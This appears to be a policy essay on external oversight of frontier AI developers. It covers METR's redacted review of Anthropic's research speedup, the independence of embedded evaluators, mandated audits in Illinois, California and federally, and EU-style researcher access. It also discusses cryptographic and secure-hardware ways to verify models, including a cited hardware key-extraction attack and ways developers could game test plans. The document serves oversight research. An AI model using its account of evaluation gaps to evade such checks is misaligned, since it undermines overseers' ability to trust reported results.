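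Readers can do little to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers criticize the report but does not let them reanalyze the evidence. Reanalysis would matter because the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wide.

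Outside reviews can be published with less redaction than this. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic was probably stricter about redactions in the autumn because figures on the speed of research are more useful to a rival than most findings about safety.

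METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that no outsider could have found. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

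The public wording was not false, so an official checking it for accuracy might have approved it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with the company on a matter of judgement. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

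Giving one evaluator access does not help others who need the evidence. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, but the company declined because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. The committee's chair replied on 4 December in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy within a week. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that could keep it confidential. If the argument for regulator-only disclosure is sound, it seems to apply to a national parliament too, unless the company doubts that the committee could prevent a leak.

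### Critics whom the company has chosen

One objection to embedded assessment is that a company will invite assessors it expects to be lenient. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

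In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected the company to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see what had changed. Together with the November findings, this is good evidence that a reviewer invited by a company can still criticize it, but it doesn't show what a reviewer Anthropic would never have invited might have found.

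Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot send them away. Charnock and colleagues propose protections common in finance. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between assessments, wait before taking a job with a company they had examined, and never accept payment that depended on the result. Serious concerns would go first to a senior manager, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies may not accept reporting to governments while assessments are voluntary.

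The objection that confidentiality agreements silence critics is harder to answer, because confidentiality restricted the evidence in METR's November report, though not the verdict. A contract can limit the damage by protecting evaluators from lawsuits for work within the agreed scope, preserving their right to report wrongdoing to the authorities, and letting them say when a redaction matters. Secrecy may also fail to protect the company, since a court can order an auditor to hand over its files. An American court, for example, made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's confidential report on a data breach.

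Publishing more evidence would help with both objections. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders have little reason to defer to an evaluator's judgement. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. Rival developers can also learn enough to try the same safety measures. Cotra works at METR, which would face more criticism under a rule requiring such publication, and acknowledges that METR did not fully meet that standard in the Hugging Face investigation. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, so nobody could repeat the analysis exactly.

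### Audits required by law

A company that is legally required to undergo an assessment cannot cancel it when it is going badly. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but a company that had promised little would pass easily, even if its tests were scientifically poor. The framework that OpenAI published for California is worded in general terms, which suggests that this is a real danger.

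California has passed two laws that separate these jobs. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety and risk, while AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors who assess compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Verifiers under SB 813 could do more of the checking that public disclosure allows than auditors under AB 1405, because they could assess whether a model is dangerous even if its developer has broken no rule.

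Neither scheme is operating yet. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps for auditors. Governor Newsom also asked for advice on requiring large developers to host verifiers on site and have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified. The state's November recommendations call for mandatory independent oversight, which the Legislature would have to enact.

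Certification would exclude the least qualified verifiers, but a company could still shop around among the rest. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient ones may get more work. The state could avoid this by assigning verifiers to companies, or by requiring a company to disclose every verifier it had approached.

The federal deadline is much sooner. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. OpenAI already presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz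 finds this plausible, which suggests that the accord requires considerably less than Altman asked for.

### Researchers whom an authority approves

The European Union has a different model for social media and search. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers propose the topic, which must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A national regulator, usually in the country where the platform is based, decides whether to approve each applicant. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and make their results available to the public for free.

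The company therefore does not choose who studies it or what they investigate. It can object within 15 days that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then suggest another way to provide the data. This is closer to criticism from people the company did not appoint than any embedded assessment is. A second team could also apply for the same data, which would allow it to repeat the study.

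The detailed rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025. Article 40 also covers public platform data, such as posts and view counts, but early access to this data was poor. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. If companies resist sharing public posts, an AI developer would probably put up much more resistance to sharing its training records.

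The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Such a provision could cover test results for individual questions, records of how many times a developer ran a test, and searches of the training data. A researcher checking whether a benchmark had leaked into the training data could submit its questions and receive the number of matches without seeing the data.

### Release by the regulator

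An authority that already holds the files could share them itself. The legal scholar Christopher Morten proposed this for American agencies in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023). A trade secret loses its value mainly when competitors use it, so an agency could give the material to researchers, journalists or public-interest groups who agreed not to use it to compete or pass it to anyone who would. The agency would decide who could see the material, for what purpose and under what safeguards.

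This would give outsiders access to material that companies have to submit by law, without a new agreement with each company. But the AI Office can release only what it has requested and kept, and both Article 78 of the AI Act and SB 53's exemption from public records law favor confidentiality, so legislators would probably have to change the rules first. Conditions on use are also easier to enforce against a university than against a journalist's anonymous source, and they offer little protection for hazardous test questions, because a single leak could do the damage.

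Delayed release would be simpler, because the authority would not have to vet anyone. Legislators could set a date when each document's confidentiality expires, after which the authority would publish it unless the developer showed that publication could still do harm. This would suit the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, because that evidence will help rivals less as methods change. Scientists could then reanalyse it, and a company would know that its claims would eventually be checked in public.

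### Checking a model without seeing it

Technical methods can keep a model secret while someone tests it. One is a secure computing environment, a part of a processor that encrypts the data it works on and produces a signed statement of which program ran. A developer could load its weights and an evaluator could load its questions, and neither would see the other's material. This is especially useful for tests of biological risk, since the questions would be less likely to leak into training data or reach an attacker.

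Running a language model in a trusted execution environment slows it by less than 7% in most typical uses, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Security is a bigger problem than speed. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted secret keys from such environments on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their attack required physical access to the machine. A developer that hosts the test in its own data centre has that access, so a neutral host would be safer.

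A cryptographic proof does not depend on trusting the machine. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model:

C = H(w, r)

Here w stands for the weights, r is a secret random number, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The developer cannot later find different weights that give the same C. When an evaluator sends a question x, the developer returns the answer y with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produce y from x while revealing nothing else about them.

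*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model. If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one run of the 640-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 12 hours, and proving a test of 500 questions would take about 6,200 hours. Split perfectly across the 9,300 chips that trained the model, the work for the whole test would take around 40 minutes. It could take much longer in practice, particularly for models that reason at length before they answer. A company might well be able to do this for a few important tests, but not for every customer's question.

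Proofs about training are harder to produce. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) produced them for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. Their method lets a developer prove its answer to a question about its training data, such as whether the data include a certain copyrighted work. It keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the architecture.

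These methods partly restore the ability to repeat tests, because anyone the developer allows to submit questions could rerun a test on the same model. They don't show whether the test was a good one. An evaluator would still have to make the judgement about refusals that Martino Lena found in OpenAI's system card.

The commitment is useful even without a proof, and takes almost no work to produce. If a developer published one for each model on release, an auditor could later confirm that it had received the same weights, which would have helped in the dispute over which model Google's Deep Think mode was running on. A developer could also commit to its test plan before running the tests and reveal the plan with the results. Readers could then check whether the developer had changed the scoring rule, much as the FDA can with a drug trial. They would still need a complete list of the commitments,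 because a company could otherwise register several plans and reveal only the one with the best results.
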